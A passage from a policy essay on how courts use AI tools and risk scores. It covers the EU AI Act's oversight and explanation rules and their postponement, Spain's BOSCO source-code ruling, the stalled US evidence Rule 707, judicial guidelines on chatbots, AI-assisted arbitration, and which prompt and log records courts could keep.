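| Drafts the reasons or the decision from the case file | Yes |
| Picks precedents by analysing the facts of the case | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | No |
| Transcribes hearings | No |
| Improves the style of a judgment the judge has written | No |
| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it missed | No, if it doesn't suggest answers |

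These distinctions are sensible, but some of them depend on what a judge types. The same chatbot can polish a finished paragraph or invent the argument in it. The appeal judges in Payalef's case could not tell which had happened, so they could not have placed the tool in this table. The European Commission avoids the problem by looking at a system's intended purpose, and does not treat the circumstances in which a court uses it as decisive. That works for specialised court software, but it is much less clear how it applies to a general chatbot that a judge opens on a phone.

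This category may include a court-appointed expert's software if the expert works on the court's instructions, but it excludes software for the parties' own lawyers and experts.

The Act has a separate entry for risk scores that help law enforcement authorities assess the risk of reoffending. The European Commission counts criminal courts as both judicial and law enforcement authorities for this purpose. But the Act regulates only AI systems, which it defines by their ability to infer how to produce an output. A clerk adding up four items on a sheet probably isn't using one. Since most risk scores in courts are simple formulas, the Act might not cover many of them, including some that are secret.

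### Oversight, notice and explanation

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. The person overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

Knowing that people trust machines too much doesn't enable a judge to tell whether a particular score is wrong. The warnings that Wisconsin attaches to COMPAS have the same weakness. The duty to make outputs interpretable may help more, especially if regulators interpret it as requiring that judges see which facts raised a score.

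Anyone who uses a high-risk system to help decide about a person must also tell that person about its use, although separate rules govern law enforcement. The duty is modest, but people need to know that a score exists before they can contest it.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can apply when a judge consults a system's score or draft.

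If A's judge explains that the high score was one factor, and that the pending charge and the missed hearing mattered more, this would probably satisfy Article 86. It would not tell A how the score was produced. The explanation may also be wrong about what influenced the judge, because the Article 86 right depends on people reporting their influences accurately, and the magistrates Dhami studied often seemed unable to do that.

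### What applies now

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes courts. Delays in writing the technical standards were one reason, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For systems already in service when the rules start to apply, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A court that installs drafting software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to comply.

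Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it has formally applied since August 2026, but the rules that make a system high-risk are postponed. A defendant could argue that a system's presence on the Act's list is enough to trigger the right, while a court could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. The defendant's reading fits the text a little better, but relying on it before December 2027 is risky.

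Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that a different duty already applies. People who publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This might cover some judgments. But the Act exempts text that a human has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility, and a judge who signs a judgment will normally claim both. An outsider can't tell whether the judge reviewed the draft carefully or only glanced at it.

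### The source code in Spain

Spain's Supreme Court required disclosure of a program's hidden steps on a different ground, the public's right to see government information. Since 2017 the program, called BOSCO, has helped decide which households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, concluded that BOSCO was denying the discount to people entitled to it, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing copyright and security, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

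In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code. It did not accept that the state's copyright was enough to keep the public from examining how a program decides on people's rights. On security, it observed that outside scrutiny can also help find and fix weaknesses.

Access to a program can matter even if the rules it applies are public, as BOSCO shows. The law set out who qualified for the discount, and the question was whether the program followed it. The Dutch probation services had a similar problem with OxRec, whose published formula did not match the code they ran. Under a ruling like the Spanish one, an outsider might have found the fault sooner.

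Disclosing the code solves only the problem of secrecy. It works well for BOSCO because the program applies written rules, which a programmer can read in the code. The code of a machine-learned score would reveal much less without the numbers that the program learned in training, and most readers could not understand those numbers anyway. A pensioner who lost the discount still needs someone like Civio to read the code, and Civio took about seven years to get it.

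### The American rule that stalled

American lawyers have focused on evidence at trial. Federal rules require an expert witness to show that any AI tool behind the testimony is reliable. The rules are less clear about a non-expert witness who reports what a machine produced. No evidence rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, an example from law professor Jeffrey Bellin cited in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

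A proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. Judges and lawyers published a first version in August 2025 and received mixed comments. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

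The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) rewrote the proposal in May. The new text covers only AI, requires notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases a court could accept other proof, such as convincing tests with a low error rate.

The explanatory note attached to the new text at least partly addresses all three losses. The note would have judges counter secrecy by asking whether the opposing party received enough information about how and why the process works, and whether independent evaluators have access to the system. They would also check what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, which is a good way to find out whether an account of the result is faithful.

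The note says a judge should usually exclude a system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But the party offering the result can still get it admitted if an expert explains how the developers trained the system and shows, for instance through validation studies, that it is rarely wrong. Chesterman describes the approval of medicines in the same way. This approach seems reasonable for a program that compares two faces, because researchers can test it on pairs whose answer they know.

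None of this is law. In May, the committee decided to consult technology experts before going further, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that a rule could not take effect for more than three years. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

Even if the rule survives, it will do little for people like Loomis, because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing, where American courts use risk scores. A score that helps to set someone's sentence would not have to meet the new standard that applies to a forensic program that helps to convict them.

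### Rules for judges who use language models

When a judge uses a model, the parties depend on whatever rules the court has adopted for itself. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) had been in place for about six months when the appeal judges annulled Payalef's conviction. The directives allow judges and staff to use generative AI for tasks such as drafting and summarising, but they require trained professionals to review every result before it enters a case and forbid anyone to delegate a judicial decision to a machine.

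The directives advise writing clear, precise and detailed prompts, but they do not require anyone to keep the prompts or tell the parties that a model was involved. The province therefore has no way to show that a human made the decision, as its rules require.

Under the judiciary's guidance, first issued in December 2023, judges in England and Wales who use AI properly generally need not describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. A litigant would therefore learn that a judge had used a model only if the judge chose to mention it, as Lord Justice Birss did. The guidance holds judges personally responsible for what they publish in their names and recommends against using chatbots for legal analysis.

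Quebec's 2026 guidelines go beyond a recommendation and bar judges from using these tools for legal reasoning. A ban is easier to understand than a duty to keep "control", and it would spare judges the temptation to accept a draft that already contains a conclusion. But it is no easier to enforce, because a proofread decision looks the same whether or not the judge obeyed the ban.

Colombia's Constitutional Court told judges in 2024 to make clear where and how they use tools such as ChatGPT. It was reviewing a case from January 2023, in which a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether an autistic boy's family should pay fees for his therapy. The judge put some of the legal questions to ChatGPT and quoted both the questions and the answers in his judgment, which was in the boy's favour. The Court found that he had not handed over the decision to ChatGPT, because he had already reached and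 justified it on other grounds.

The Colombian judge's use of ChatGPT was arguably less careful than the other guidelines would recommend, since he asked it about the central legal issue. But the parties could see what he had asked and dispute the answers, which Payalef never had the chance to do. Disclosure alone still relies on the judge's honesty, and it can't reliably show whether the judge formed a view before or after consulting the model. A judge can write, perhaps without realising the mistake, that the model merely confirmed an existing view when it actually supplied that view.

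### Checking the summary before the award

Private arbitration offers a more ambitious model. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has provided an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, if both sides agree to use it. The software summarises the claims and evidence, and the parties check and correct the summary before the software drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and signs it.

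This exposes a step that courts usually hide. If software summarised Person A's file as "missed a hearing", A's lawyer could point out, before anybody had formed a view, that A was in hospital. Payalef's lawyer could have corrected the claim that the prosecution had played the video at trial.

The summary is only the first half of the process, however. Both parties may agree that it is accurate and still not know why the draft favours one of them. A language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its result. The human arbitrator also starts with a finished draft, which may anchor the final decision.

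The method needs two parties with time to read, so it would not suit a three-minute bail hearing or a debt case in which the defendant never replies. Consent also matters, because a builder who dislikes the procedure can insist on a human arbitrator, but a defendant can't choose another way for the court to consider bail.

EU law treats software for binding arbitration much like software for judges, and the same postponed rules apply to both. The European Commission notes that 2025 amendments to the directive on consumer disputes will also give consumers who settle a dispute outside court a right to know about automated decision-making and to request a human review of the outcome. These consumers would then have a clearer right to be told about the software than a defendant in Esquel has.

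### Which records would be enough?

Most of these rules require someone to explain a decision after it is made. A record made at the time is better evidence, because nobody has to remember or reconstruct anything. The records a court should keep depend on the system.

For a points-based score, disclosure needs to include the answers and their sources, the version of the formula and the cut-offs, and the page the judge saw. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and get exactly the same result. This information would have exposed the false entry in A's record, and the first person to compare a recorded OxRec calculation with the published one would have found the swapped formulas. Providing it takes little extra work, since the software already has it when it prints the page.

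*Judge AI* found that a language model may give a different answer when run a second time, and companies also withdraw old models. The court therefore has to save the reply, along with the prompt, the attached documents and the model's name and version. The record should also include the provider's hidden instructions, but a court can only get those by requiring them when it buys the service.

| Record | What it can show |
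|---|---|
| Prompt and attached documents | Whether the judge asked for an answer or for help with wording, and what the model was given |
| Model's reply | Which arguments and citations came from the model |
| Successive drafts | What the judge changed, and when |
| A dated note of the judge's view before opening the reply | Whether the judge had a view of their own |

The last of these, a note of one or two sentences, would take the least effort and may be the most valuable. If Liu is right about the value of pausing to think, writing the note might improve the decision as well as document it. But judges in a busy court could end up pasting in a stock phrase without thinking.

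A perfect set of records would show that the model recommended detention and that the judge adopted the recommendation, but not what inside the model led to it. A tester could investigate this by, for instance, changing A's age in the saved prompt and running it many times. The records can't make a model's explanation faithful, but they let someone look for evidence that it isn't.

Logs are useless if the court deletes them too early. When the AI Act's high-risk rules take effect, users will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which is a short time in litigation. Payalef's case returned to the appeal court in March 2026, five months after the first appeal ruling and even longer after the trial, so any logs from the trial could have been deleted by then or soon afterwards. A court would do better to keep them until the last appeal is over. The Act also doesn't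 specify that these logs must contain the prompt and the reply.

### Would keeping records threaten judges' independence?

Chubut's highest court raised a serious objection, that judges need privacy to deliberate independently. A losing party who could read every idea a judge discarded would find something to complain about in almost any case. A government could do more harm with a searchable archive of what its judges ask. Concern about the profiling of judges led France in 2019 to make it a crime to use their names in published judgments to analyse or predict how they decide.

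The objection is weak when applied to records of risk scores. A score, like a police report, is information that someone else gives the judge, so keeping a record of how it was calculated reveals nothing about the judge's deliberations.

The case for secrecy is stronger for prompts, but a judge who types a half-formed view into a public chatbot has already shared it with a company. The English guidance warns judges to treat anything they enter into such a chatbot as published to the whole world. It would be strange if secrecy then protected the conversation only from the defendant. But a judge using a secure system run by the court can reasonably expect some privacy.

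Judges have good reason to object if the justice ministry or the vendor can read the records. The court could instead keep them sealed and let a judge from outside the case decide whether a party has sufficient grounds to see the relevant part. Judges would lose some privacy, but a judge accused without good reason, as Xavier Rodriguez may have been, could use the records as a defense.
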